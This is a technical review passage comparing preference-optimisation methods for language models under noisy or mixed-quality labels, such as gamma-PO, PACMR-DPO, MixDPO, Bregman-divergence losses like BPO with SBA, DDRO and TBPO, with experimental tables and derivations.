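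The experiments are consistent with the more modest interpretation. The table shows the average of the two AlpacaEval 2 win rates and the Arena-Hard win rate for Mistral-7B.

| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 26.9 | 24.9 | 23.1 |
| SimPO with soft labels | 27.1 | 25.9 | 24.1 |
| SimPO with the beta-DPO rule | 27.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| SimPO with gamma-PO | 29.0 | 26.3 | 24.7 |

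gamma-PO comes first in every column, but its lead over SimPO is 2.1 points without flips and 1.6 with 20% flips. A method that worked by neutralising wrong labels should gain ground as they become more common. At 20%, its first place also rests entirely on Arena-Hard, since the beta-DPO rule beats it on both AlpacaEval measures. gamma-PO looks like a generally useful adjustment to SimPO (it raised the average by 2.1 to 5.8 points on four models) with no special power over label noise.

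### Learning the weights

PACMR-DPO doesn't start from a rule about which pairs deserve trust. It borrows bilevel optimisation from research on classification, where, as *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes, a program can set each example's weight by trying an update and checking the result on a small set with clean labels. Clean preference labels are expensive, so Qu and colleagues replace the check with one that needs no labels. Each training step goes like this:

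1. **Try an update.** A small network turns the implicit rewards of the two responses into a weight between 0 and 1 for each pair. The program makes a trial DPO update with these weights.
2. **Check for consistency.** The trial model judges other pairs from the same noisy data. The program keeps the verdicts with a confidence of at least 60%, translates those prompts into Chinese and back, and measures how far the model's judgements change.
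3. **Adjust the weighting network.** Pairs whose gradient would also make the judgements more consistent get more weight, and the others get less. To avoid an expensive second derivative, the program nudges the model slightly both ways along the relevant direction and compares each pair's loss.
4. **Make the real update** with the new weights.

In the earlier example, flipping 20% of the labels turns a true preference of 90% into 74% in the data. DPO would recover the 90% if labels favouring A had 3.2 times the weight of labels favouring B, because the ratio of 0.74 × 3.2 to 0.26 is about 9 to 1. Qu and colleagues prove that ideal bilevel optimisation finds this weighting, but their proof uses clean labels for the check. The method doesn't have clean labels, so it checks for consistency instead, and a model that is consistently wrong passes that check.

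They trained Llama-2-7B for one pass on summarisation (TL;DR) and HH-RLHF dialogue, and GPT-5.1 compared the results with those of DPO trained on the same noisy labels. A score of 1 means equal to DPO, and 2 means better in every comparison. "Fixed weight" sets the weight to sigma(beta · margin) instead of learning it, and "clean check" uses correct labels in the second step.

| Data and flip rate | Dr.DPO | Fixed weight | Clean check | PACMR-DPO | Mean weight, right labels | Mean weight, flipped |
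|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.41 | 1.48 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| TL;DR, 30% | 1.52 | 1.53 | 1.52 | 1.53 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| TL;DR, 40% | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| HH, 20% | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.41 | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| HH, 30% | 1.44 | 1.49 | 1.59 | 1.61 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| HH, 40% | 1.24 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.24 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The learned weights separate flipped labels from correct ones quite well on summaries, but hardly at all on dialogue with 40% flips. With 800 prompts, the difference between two scores has a standard error of very roughly 0.04. So learning the weights clearly beats the fixed weight in two of the six settings, and in the other four the scores are too close to tell which is better.

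The fixed weight gets most of the benefit in most settings without changing the objective during training. It does this by removing DPO's extra push on contradicted labels. With beta = 0.1, DPO's push is 0.088 at a margin of −20 and 0.012 at a margin of 20, and the fixed weight reduces both to 0.0105. The learned version is sensitive to its confidence threshold. On summaries with 20% flips, raising the threshold from 60% to 70% lowered the score from 1.48 to 1.34, a bigger drop than any of the learned version's gains over the fixed weight.

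One input to the weighting network, the sum of the two implicit rewards, could in principle help with mixed-quality data. Qu and colleagues suggest that it reflects the overall quality of both responses, but their experiments don't test whether it does. An implicit reward only measures how far the policy has moved from the reference on a response, so the sum wouldn't necessarily distinguish a pair of bad responses from a pair of good ones.

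### Does difficulty mean a bad label?

Most of these methods treat a small margin or a high loss as a warning sign. Two examples show how this can go wrong.

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?", and the chosen and rejected responses are identical except that the chosen one ends in 408 and the rejected one in 418. A weak model gives the two almost the same probability, so the margin is near zero and the loss is high. The label is right, and the model needs to learn from pairs like this.

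Sun and colleagues illustrate a clear preference with two responses to a question about how to relieve work stress. One suggests sharing your worries with friends or family, and the other suggests drinking more alcohol. If the annotator clicks on the wrong one, the pair is easy but its label is flipped. A filter that drops pairs with small quality gaps keeps this pair because its gap is so large. A filter that drops pairs with high loss removes it, but only if the model already favors the better response.

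So a margin near zero and a large negative margin mean different things, and only the second is much evidence of a flip. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a limit on what anyone can do with the first. Suppose flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely beforehand and we know the true reward gap, d. Even the best possible test for a flip, given one label, errs with probability

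1/(1 + e^d)

An honest judge picks the less popular response 10% of the time when judges split 90–10, and 40% of the time when they split 60–40, which is close to a coin toss. Finding every flipped label among n pairs takes preference gaps of about log n, measured in log-odds. For 20,000 pairs that is 9.9, a gap so wide that an honest judge would pick the less popular response only once in 20,000 labels. Flips on close calls do less damage, though, because honest judges would often have given the same label anyway, 40% of the time for a 60–40 pair.

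In reward models, high loss can work well for detecting mislabeled pairs. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, flipped 40% of the labels in a dataset and looked at the 40% of pairs with the highest loss. In an ordinary reward model, 78% of those pairs had flipped labels. Dropping all the high-loss pairs would cut the flip rate in the remaining data from 40% to about 15%, but it would also remove about 15% of the pairs with unflipped labels.

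Language models trained with DPO seem to be much worse at detecting flipped labels. Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, keeps a pair's weight at 1 unless the policy contradicts the label strongly enough. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it flagged only 30–31% of the flipped pairs and 11–13% of the others, so at best half of its flags were right. Luo and colleagues compared it with PLC-DPO, which mixes the losses for the given and the swapped label according to the pair's margin. The table shows win rates against DPO trained on clean labels, and how much of each method's total correction fell on pairs with flipped labels.

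| Flips | DPO | rDPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO | PLC-DPO correction on flips | RW-DPO correction on flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | – | 53.8 | 52.8 | – | – |
| 10% | 45.9 | 49.4 | 53.7 | 53.4 | 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 41.7 | 46.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 34.5 | 40.0 | 54.0 | 55.1 | 30% | 51% |

PLC-DPO's corrections target wrong labels no better than random ones would, yet it performs just as well. Luo and colleagues measured this on the final model, so the corrections may have been better targeted earlier in training. Both methods also beat clean-label DPO when no flips are added. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the methods work by finding bad labels. A simpler explanation is that they limit how strongly DPO trains on pairs it can't fit, which helps whether or not the label is wrong. That would also explain why PACMR-DPO matches Dr.DPO on dialogue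 with 40% flips, where PACMR-DPO's weights barely distinguish flipped labels from clean ones.

A model that picks its own training data can also reinforce its mistakes, because it tends to keep the pairs that agree with them. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues train two reward models, each of which chooses low-loss pairs for the other. They also sort the data at the start of every pass, from the largest margin to the smallest. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models.

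| Training on HH-RLHF | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Easy-to-hard order, no filtering | 73.7 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| Model filters by its own loss | 71.2 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| Two models filter for each other, random order | 75.1 | 74.1 | 72.3 |
| Two models and easy-to-hard order | 77.6 | 76.2 | 74.4 |

The self-filtering run probably also used the easy-to-hard order. If so, filtering made the results worse, most of all with 40% flips. The order alone adds about 7 points, a large gain for a change that removes no data. It adds as much without flips as with them, so again the benefit isn't specific to wrong labels.

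### What small-margin pairs can still teach

The argument for filtering is that pairs of similar responses do harm under a comparison loss, since both responses tend to lose probability together. Pang and colleagues ran DPO on sets of 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model rated each response. As expected, the trained models were worse when the ratings within pairs were closer. Selective DPO therefore discards the harder half of the pairs.

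Pang and colleagues agree about the problem but propose a different solution. They attribute the problem to training on close pairs with a comparison loss, and think the chosen responses in those pairs are still worth imitating. Their method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs by rating difference and runs DPO from the largest difference to the smallest. It finishes with SFT on the chosen responses of the 7,387 pairs whose ratings differ by less than 0.5, about an eighth of the data.

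Using SFT on close pairs has an advantage that the MixDPO paper doesn't mention. If two responses are about equally good, imitating the wrong one matters little, so a flipped label on a close pair does much less harm under SFT than under DPO. This doesn't help with flipped labels on clear pairs. In UltraFeedback the ratings also determine the labels, so a badly wrong rating produces a flipped pair with a large apparent difference, which MixDPO will treat as one of its easiest. Two equally bad responses also differ little in rating, so MixDPO will imitate a bad answer.

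| Method, on Llama-3-8B | Length-corrected | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| SFT starting model | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| DPO with an SFT term on every pair | 4.3% | 8.5% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| MixDPO, SFT on rating differences below 1 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| MixDPO, SFT on rating differences below 1.5 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

These are AlpacaEval 2 scores with GPT-4.1 as the judge. MixDPO's gain is large. In an ablation, dropping the close pairs instead of imitating them noticeably lowered the length-corrected win rate, which is the best evidence that the pairs are worth keeping. On Arena-Hard, however, MixDPO scored lower than DPO, at 16.6% versus 20.4%.

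The result is also fragile. Widening the SFT stage to about half the data more than cancels the gain. Pang and colleagues also tried swapping the closest tenth of the pairs with the next closest tenth, so that DPO trained on the closest pairs and SFT on slightly clearer ones. The length-corrected rate fell to 8.7%, below that of plain DPO. They present this as a test of robustness to errors in the ratings. It is the nearest they come to testing noise, but it only changes which stage some pairs are used in and doesn't flip any labels.

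It isn't obvious why imitation should help here. When they ran SFT on every chosen response in UltraFeedback, the length-corrected rate dropped to 0.3%, and they suggest that those responses aren't good enough for full SFT. The final stage might work for another reason, such as shortening the answers that DPO had lengthened. Running SFT on a random eighth of the pairs after the same DPO stage would help to settle this.

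The paper also tests whether the absolute quality of a pair matters, which is the key question for mixed-quality data. It compares DPO on 2,000 pairs in which both responses had the same high rating with DPO on 2,000 pairs in which both had the same low rating. The low-quality pairs gave slightly better results on Llama (2.9% against 2.7%) and slightly worse ones on Mistral (3.3% against 4.2%). But pairs with equal ratings contain no preference to learn, so these results are weak evidence about pairs like the four-minute egg, where one bad answer is better than another.

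### Do models learn the right labels first?

Trusting every pair early on and down-weighting the suspicious ones later works only if the model learns from the right labels before it memorises the wrong ones. In image classification, researchers have often found that neural networks first learn the general pattern, which fits the correct labels, and only later memorise the exceptions. Methods that select examples with a small loss depend on this order, and Zhang and colleagues took theirs from that literature. Some classification research instead advises putting more weight on hard examples, but *LiLAW* (2025) points out that this assumes clean labels.

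The evidence for preference losses is patchy. Zhang and colleagues found that some pairs in HH-RLHF keep a high loss over several passes, and that a reward model trained only on low-loss pairs, in sets half the size of the full dataset, led to a better policy than one trained on everything. On helpfulness, the policy won 40.7% of comparisons and lost 21.6%, against 32.0% and 25.0% with the full dataset. So suspicious pairs can still be identified by their loss for a while. They can't all be mislabelled, though, because a policy whose reward model was trained only on high-loss pairs still won more often than it lost on harmlessness (34.0% to 20.0%), which would be surprising if most of the labels were backwards.

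Early in training, DPO mostly reinforces rankings the model already has. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* followed Pythia-2.8B through five passes over HH-RLHF. Until the model began to overfit, it rarely changed which response in a pair was more probable, and mostly widened the gap where its ranking already matched the label. The model is therefore slow to learn labels that contradict its initial ranking, whether those labels are right or wrong. The margin relative to the reference policy also rose on pairs whose ranking still contradicted the label. Feedback methods use that margin, so their signal can fade before the ranking changes.

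In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, a second pass over the data raised the share of correct flags from 17–42% to 24–50%, depending on the flip rate. By contrast, *Command A* (2025), which describes a large language model, reports that its reward models memorised so much that performance collapsed on a second pass. The developers therefore used each pair once, starting with about 4 million lower-quality pairs and ending with 350,000 high-quality ones. This is also a curriculum, but it orders pairs by how far the developers trust them rather than by difficulty.

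In a single pass, the model's margin on a new pair can't reflect memorisation of that pair's label, because the model hasn't trained on it yet. But the first pairs get their weights from a model that has learned almost nothing about the task. In DPO, every margin starts at zero, so the margins initially give no basis for weighting one pair differently from another. This favours waiting before down-weighting any pairs. How long to wait depends on when the margins become informative and, with several passes, also on when memorisation sets in. Deliberately flipping some labels and tracking the margins of flipped and unflipped pairs separately through a DPO run would show when each happens.

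## Bregman divergences in the penalty and in the loss

Giving some pairs more weight can change the policy that training would reach with unlimited data, or only the path to it. Bregman divergences, a family of distance measures that includes KL, help distinguish the two cases. Some researchers use them as a penalty on how far the policy moves from the reference policy, and others use them as a loss that measures how far the policy's odds are from the odds in the labels. Changing the divergence during training changes the policy that unlimited data would produce when the divergence is the penalty, but not when it is the loss.

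### The gap between a curve and its tangent

Take a strictly convex function h, whose graph always bends upwards, and draw its tangent at a point y. The graph lies above the tangent everywhere else. The Bregman divergence of x from y is the height of the gap at x:

D(x, y) = h(x) − h(y) − h′(y) · (x − y)

It is zero when x equals y and positive otherwise. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can change when x and y trade places.

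Alfano and colleagues compare two policies by applying h to the probability of each response and adding up the gaps. The sum of h over all responses is the *mirror map*. The discussion below mainly uses the slope of h, which they write as φ⁻¹. If h(x) = x log x, the slope is log x + 1 and the gaps add up to the KL divergence. If h(x) = x², the slope is 2x and the gaps add up to the squared distance.

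| Mirror map | Slope | Change in slope from 0.01 to 0.02 | Change in slope from 0.50 to 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x log x (KL) | log x + 1 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| x² (squared distance) | 2x | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Moving a probability from 1% to 2% and moving it from 50% to 51% both add one percentage point, but the first doubles the probability and the second raises it by only 2%. The logarithm therefore changes much more in the first move, while the squared map changes equally in both. The gaps follow the same pattern, at 0.0039 and 0.0001 for KL and 0.0001 in both cases for squared distance.

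### A penalty other than KL

In the RLHF goal, Alfano and colleagues replace the KL penalty with the Bregman divergence of any mirror map:

maximise: average reward − beta · D(policy, reference policy)

They expected different maps to suit different kinds of faulty data, since the map determines which changes in probability are expensive. Their main theorem recovers the reward from the best policy, as the derivation of DPO does. The proof goes like this:

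1. Raising the probability of a response y slightly increases the penalty at the rate beta · [φ⁻¹(π(y)) − φ⁻¹(ref(y))].
2. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. The reward minus this rate must therefore be the same number, c, for every response.
3. Solving for the reward gives

reward(y) = beta · [φ⁻¹(best policy(y)) − φ⁻¹(ref(y))] + c

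As in DPO, c cancels between the two responses of a pair, which leaves the loss:

loss = −log sigma(beta · [φ⁻¹(π(chosen)) − φ⁻¹(ref(chosen)) − φ⁻¹(π(rejected)) + φ⁻¹(ref(rejected))])

If φ⁻¹ is the logarithm, this is DPO, and c is the familiar beta · log Z.

The second step works only if the best policy gives every response some probability, since a response with zero probability has none to move elsewhere. The theorem therefore requires that the reference policy give every response some probability and that the slope fall to minus infinity as a response's probability approaches zero. The slope condition keeps the best policy from dropping any response completely, and it holds for the logarithm but not for the squared map.

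Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the reference policy gives them equal probability, their rewards differ by 2.2, and beta is 1. With KL, the best policy gives the better response a probability of 90%. If φ⁻¹ is the log-odds, log x − log(1 − x), that probability is 75%. With the squared map, the two probabilities would have to differ by 1.1, which is impossible, so the better response gets all the probability and the formula for the reward fails.

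Alfano and colleagues obtain ORPO from the log-odds map by making the reference policy uniform, so that its terms cancel, and adding an imitation term by hand. The theorem accounts for ORPO's comparison term but not its imitation term. With a uniform reference, the penalty is the mirror map up to a constant, so it discourages the policy from concentrating on a few responses.

The match with ORPO is also inexact. In practice, ORPO uses the average log-probability per token, and the resulting values don't add up to 1 over all responses, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. If ORPO used the probability of the whole response, that probability would be so close to zero that its log-odds and logarithm would be practically identical. The comparison term would then be practically the same as CPO's with beta = 1.

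### When the map changes during training

In the first version of their paper, Alfano and colleagues let φ⁻¹ depend on the fraction of training completed. They wrote that this is equivalent to changing the Bregman penalty during training.

That description of the comparison term is fair at any single step, because the theorem links each map to a penalty. A beta schedule is the simplest example. Multiplying the logarithm by 2 doubles the KL penalty, which is the same as doubling beta. Other changes to the map alter the penalty's shape as well as its strength.

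But the derivation assumes one fixed penalty and describes the policy that is best under it. In the earlier example with two responses, suppose that training with the log-odds map has reached its ideal of 75%, which corresponds to the correct reward gap of 2.2. Switching to the logarithm reduces the gap for the same policy to log 3, or 1.1. Training then starts pushing the policy towards 90%, even though the labels haven't changed and the policy already fitted them perfectly. A run whose map keeps changing therefore doesn't solve any single penalised problem, and the theorem describes at most the policy the run would reach if the final map stayed in place for long enough.

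Language adds a more practical difficulty. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and multiples of the logarithm are the only smoothly increasing functions that turn every product into a sum. A response of 200 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a total probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. The logarithm of that is −139, which is easy to train with. The squared map has a slope of about 10⁻⁶⁰ at that probability, so the response has almost no effect on the comparison term. The map with slope −1/√x satisfies the theorem's condition, but its slope there is about −10³⁰. Other maps can thus make the training signal vanish or explode as responses get longer, unless the developer also changes how the loss treats length.

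With KL, but not with other maps, penalising the whole response is the same as adding up the average penalties at each token. The proof treats the probability of a whole response as the variable, so it covers a penalty on whole responses rather than one at each token.

TA-MPO, the schedule that moves from imitation to comparison, keeps the same mirror map throughout training, despite having "mirror" in its name. Both of its terms always use the logarithm. Only their weights change, and reweighting the comparison term doesn't change the penalty underlying it.

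The imitation term acts as a kind of restraint. Averaged over the data, it equals the KL divergence of the policy from the chosen responses, plus a constant. The RLHF penalty, however, is an average over the policy's own responses, and the theorem doesn't cover exchanging one for the other. So the theorem can't explain why the sigmoid schedule did better than the static sum on gemma-7b, or why the same schedule did no better than SFT on the ant.

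### The search came back to KL

The evolutionary search on simulated robots could learn the mirror map, so it tested whether a different one would help. When Alfano and colleagues kept the standard outer function, log sigma, the search returned to the logarithm, and therefore to KL. The improvements came from changing the outer function, g, which turns the difference between two implied rewards into a score for the pair.

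They justify other choices of g by treating preference learning as classification. Suppose judges prefer A with probability p. The average score for a margin of m, minus the average score for a margin of −m, is

(2p − 1) · [g(m) − g(−m)]

If g is increasing and p is above one half, this is positive whenever m is positive, so the best margin favours A whatever the shape of g. The result also holds with label noise, as long as fewer than half of the labels flip.

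This argument guarantees the sign of the margin but not its size. With log sigma, the best margin matches the log odds in the labels, which is the basis for the claim that DPO recovers a reward. If g(m) = m and 74% of the labels favour A, the average score is 0.74m − 0.26m = 0.48m, which increases without limit as m grows, so there is no best margin. The best outer functions found in the search also have no best margin, because their slope grows with the margin. Training with them can still produce a policy that ranks responses correctly, but the theorem no longer lets us interpret the margins as rewards.

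The search is mild evidence against changing the penalty, whether once or throughout training, because it could have found a better map but instead improved the agents by changing another part of the loss. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the search ran on robots and can miss good solutions.

### How f-divergences differ

Researchers have also generalised DPO's penalty with f-divergences, a family that includes KL and the Jensen-Shannon divergence. An f-divergence applies a convex function f to the ratio between a response's probabilities under the policy and the reference, then averages over the reference policy's responses. Repeating the derivation gives

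reward(y) = beta · f′(best policy(y) / ref(y)) + c

A Bregman penalty instead applies φ⁻¹ to each of the two probabilities and subtracts the results. The two formulas agree only when the map is the logarithm, since log(a/b) = log a − log b. KL is therefore the only divergence in both families when the reference policy isn't uniform.

If one response doubles in probability from 0.01 to 0.02 and another from 0.25 to 0.50, every f-divergence gives both the same implied reward. Under the squared map, the change in slope is 25 times as large for the second response.

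This suggests that f-divergences suit language better than most mirror maps, because they depend on the ratio between two probabilities, which can be moderate even when both are tiny. If the policy's log-probability for a response is 3 higher than the reference policy's, the ratio is about 20, whether the response has 10 tokens or 1,000.

The distinction disappears when the reference policy is uniform, because the reference probability is then constant and any function of the ratio is also a function of the policy's probability alone. The one-stage search of Alfano and colleagues had no reference policy, so it explored both families at once. They also tested f-divergences separately in preliminary robot experiments, where KL again performed best.

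Changing the f-divergence during training would have the same weakness as changing the mirror map. Each f has its own optimal policy, so the target policy would change even if the labels were perfect.

### Matching the odds in the labels

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, leave DPO's KL penalty alone and use a Bregman divergence to measure how well the policy fits the labels. They call their method Bregman Preference Optimization (BPO). It compares two numbers for each pair:

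data ratio = probability of the opposite label / probability of the given label

R = e^(−beta · margin)

If 90% of judges prefer A to B, the data ratio for a pair in which A is the chosen response is 1/9, or 0.11. DPO training starts with a margin of zero, so R starts at 1. With beta = 0.1, R reaches 0.11 when the margin is 22.

BPO minimises the average Bregman divergence of the data ratio from R. The difficulty is that nobody knows the data ratio, since a pair normally has one label. Fortunately, the loss only needs it as an average. Suppose that 90 of 100 judgements favour A. Giving each of the 90 a weight of 1/9 produces a total of 10, which is exactly the number that favour B. So the program can replace an average that involves the data ratio with an ordinary average over the opposite labels. Swapping the labels also turns R into 1/R, and the result, apart from a constant, is

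loss = h′(R) · R − h(R) − h′(1/R)

Every strictly convex generator h with a continuous second derivative gives a loss of this kind. One choice of h, corresponding to logistic regression, gives log(1 + R), which is DPO's loss in another notation.

Kim and colleagues recommend a different generator, the scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA). It adapts a measure that Basu and colleagues introduced in 1998 for robust statistical estimation:

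h(R) = (R^(1+λ) − R) / (s · λ · (λ + 1))

Here λ controls the shape and s the scale. At the start of training, SBA with s = 4 pushes up a pair's margin as strongly as DPO does. The unscaled version includes two older methods for estimating ratios as special cases, KLIEP (at λ = 0, as a limit) and LSIF (at λ = 1). The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the margin with beta = 0.1 and s = 4.

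| Loss | Margin −20 | Margin 0 | Margin 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.088 | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| SBA, λ = −0.5 | 0.136 | 0.050 | 0.018 |
| SBA, λ = 0 | 0.210 | 0.050 | 0.028 |
| SBA, λ = 0.2 | 0.292 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| SBA, λ = 1 | 1.368 | 0.050 | 0.185 |

With λ = 1, the push on a pair that the policy already ranks correctly grows with the margin, much like the push of the best losses from the robot search. For any positive λ, the push grows with the margin once the margin is large enough.

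### Different routes to the same odds

Kim and colleagues prove that every generator leads to the same ideal policy as DPO, provided the model can represent it. The table's rows look very different, but they share the ratio that determines this policy. In each row, the push at −20 is e² (about 7.4) times the push at 20, apart from rounding.

When the policy favours A by a margin of m, the gradient from a label for B is e^(beta · m) times as large as the gradient from a label for A. The total gradients from the two kinds of label cancel when labels for A outnumber labels for B by that same factor. The generator scales both gradients equally, so this balance point is the same for every generator.

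One can infer from the theorem, which concerns a fixed generator, that a training program could switch between generators without moving the ideal policy. The switch would still change the objective under the frozen-weights test. For example, going from λ = −0.5 to λ = 1 multiplies the push by about 10 at margins of −20 and 20 but leaves it unchanged at zero. Since the generator changes how hard each pair pushes but not the direction, switching generators would in effect be a schedule of example weights.

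Few schedules keep the ideal policy fixed. Changing beta, the mirror map or the mix of imitation and comparison generally moves it, as does switching to a loss outside the BPO family. For example, if 74% of labels favour A, the target margin is 10.5 for DPO with beta = 0.1 but 2.4 for IPO with tau = 0.1.

Generators that share the same ideal policy can still give different results in practice. The theorem assumes that every pair of responses can appear in the data and that training finds the minimum. Kim and colleagues note that the generator matters because real training often falls short of the ideal policy, owing to limited capacity and imperfect optimisation. When each pair has only one label and the model can memorise it, no finite margin is optimal. DPO then keeps raising the margin at a decreasing rate, while SBA with λ = 1 raises it at an increasing rate.

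Switching generators during training doesn't correct for flipped labels either, because every generator has the same target ratio. In the example where 20% flips turn a 90% preference into 74%, that target is 0.26/0.74, or 0.35, instead of 0.11. The loss has to correct the ratio itself, as rDPO does with a known flip rate.

The fixed balance between agreeing and contradicting labels also rules out a common defence against flipped labels, which is to weaken the push from labels that contradict the policy relative to those that agree with it. In every BPO loss, a contradicting label must push e^(beta · m) times as hard as an agreeing one. Qu and colleagues' fixed weight instead makes both push equally hard. The 74% of labels for A then outweigh the 26% for B at every margin, so A's margin over B grows without limit. This protects the ranking from flips but gives up the target margin.

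With s = 4, SBA pushes every pair at least as strongly as DPO does, whatever the value of λ, and the push is weakest at λ = −0.5. A flipped pair with a margin of −20 gets at least 1.5 times the push it gets under DPO, and 3.3 times when λ is 0.2.

Low-quality chosen responses are a separate problem. Kim and colleagues' proof relies on the fact that the odds between all possible responses determine the whole policy, but a real dataset covers only a tiny share of the possible pairs. For example, learning the odds between a response that says to boil an egg for four minutes and one that says one minute doesn't show how either compares with a response that says ten.

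### Do other generators help?

Kim and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF dialogues, using the same settings for every loss. GPT-4 judged how often the trained model's response beat the dataset's chosen response. Higher predictive entropy means the model's outputs are more varied.

| Method | What changes | Win rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 33.5% | 3.51 |
| DPO | – | 48.5% | 2.80 |
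| f-DPO, forward KL | Penalty | 34.5% | 3.35 |
| f-DPO, Jensen-Shannon | Penalty | 52.0% | 2.72 |
| f-DPO, chi-squared | Penalty | 53.5% | 2.37 |
| f-PO, Jensen-Shannon | Fit to DPO's ideal policy | 54.5% | 2.53 |
| BPO, KLIEP | Generator | 48.5% | 2.90 |
| BPO, LSIF | Generator | 50.5% | 2.91 |
| BPO, Basu's power, unscaled | Generator | 51.0% | 2.80 |
| BPO, SBA | Generator | 57.0% | 3.01 |

f-DPO replaces the KL penalty with an f-divergence. f-PO uses an f-divergence to compare the policy with the ideal policy of DPO. In its exact form, f-PO keeps that ideal policy, but it needs a separate reward model and extra sampling. The cheaper version in the table works directly on pairs and loses the guarantee.

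Changing the penalty improved either win rate or variety at the expense of the other, while SBA improved both. This is consistent with the idea that the target depends on the penalty but not on the generator, though it is far from proof. The win rates are all multiples of 0.5 percentage points, which suggests that each came from 200 comparisons. The difference between two rates would then have a standard error of about 5 points, so SBA's 8.5-point lead over DPO is suggestive. Its lead was larger on summaries of Reddit posts, where SBA won 61.0% of comparisons and DPO won 47.0%.

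The generators of the two Basu versions differ only by the factor s · (λ + 1), so at the same λ, choosing one over the other is like choosing a different learning rate. Yet SBA's win rate is 6 points higher than the unscaled version's. Unless the two runs used different values of λ, this gap comes from the size of the updates or from chance. At the start of training, the unscaled losses have gradients four to eight times as large as SBA's when λ is between 0 and 1. SBA's gradients are also larger than DPO's whenever the margin isn't zero, so a fair test would tune DPO's learning rate too.

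Kim and colleagues also replaced the logistic generator in f-DPO with SBA, which raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.5% with forward KL and from 52.0% to 55.0% with Jensen-Shannon. So a developer can choose the penalty and the generator separately. The penalty determines the target policy, and the generator determines how much each pair contributes during training.

SBA modestly raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Applied to SimPO on an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, it raised the length-corrected rate from 53.7% to 55.9% and the plain rate from 47.5% to 51.5%. On Mistral-7B, it raised the length-corrected rate from 15.1% to 19.1% when added to DPO and from 21.5% to 23.7% when added to SimPO.

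*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. BPO averaged 58.3 on Mistral-7B, compared with 59.3 for DPO, and 65.7 on Llama 3 8B, compared with 66.2. BPO was a baseline for the paper's own method, but the results still show that a generator that improves win rates in chat doesn't necessarily improve a model's other abilities.

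### Unpaired data, single tokens and safety

Three other methods apply ratio matching to different kinds of data and goals. Each keeps its generator fixed throughout training, as BPO does. So no one has yet directly tested a schedule that changes only the generator.

**DDRO** learns from unpaired responses that people have labelled good or bad. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) avoids the Bradley-Terry model because real preferences may not fit it. The paper instead assumes that the reference policy mixes a distribution of good responses with a distribution of bad ones, in the same proportions for every prompt.

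Suppose half of the reference policy's responses are good. If a response makes up 10% of the policy's output and 16% of the good responses, it makes up 4% of the bad ones. The ratio of its bad share to its good share is then 0.25. DDRO adjusts the policy being trained until the ratio implied by that policy matches the ratio in the data. The policy then equals the distribution of good responses.

Higuchi and Suzuki prove that if the model can represent the right answer, the error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples. But the bound also contains 1/m², where m is the probability of the least likely good response. If m is the 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ from the 200-token example, that factor is about 10¹²⁰, so the bound is of little use for real language models. The proof also doesn't cover the extra function they apply to each example's loss to prevent spikes in the gradient.

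DDRO's ideal policy is the one that SFT on the good responses would reach. The bad responses can make that policy easier to estimate, but they don't change it. If the "good" responses are mediocre, or some labels are wrong, even a perfect DDRO model will reproduce those faults. In experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters, DDRO matched or beat two older methods for unpaired data on four of five benchmarks. When Higuchi and Suzuki split a paired dataset into separate responses, DDRO performed about as well as DPO or slightly better.

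**TBPO**, the method in *TokenRatio*, matches ratios one token at a time. At each position, it compares the next token of the chosen response with that of the rejected one. Because the two tokens follow different text, the loss corrects for how promising each response already was. One version learns this correction with a small extra network, and the other estimates it from KL divergences. The two versions respectively averaged 61.0 and 60.7 on the six benchmarks with Mistral-7B, and 70.4 and 70.5 with Llama 3 8B, and both beat DPO and BPO.

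TBPO uses SBA with a fixed λ. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that adjusting λ could help with noisy preferences by shifting emphasis between confident and uncertain pairs. Any such benefit would have to come from how training proceeds, because λ doesn't change the target for a given set of labels. A flipped label might also do damage at many positions, because TBPO turns one judgement about two responses into a series of judgements about their tokens.

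**BSO** (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to safety. It subtracts a penalty, C, from the reward of any unsafe response, swaps the labels of pairs in which the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, and drops pairs in which both are unsafe. With the logistic generator, the loss is the same as that of SafeDPO, an earlier method. Automatic scoring models rated the models trained with SBA as both safer and more helpful than SafeDPO's.

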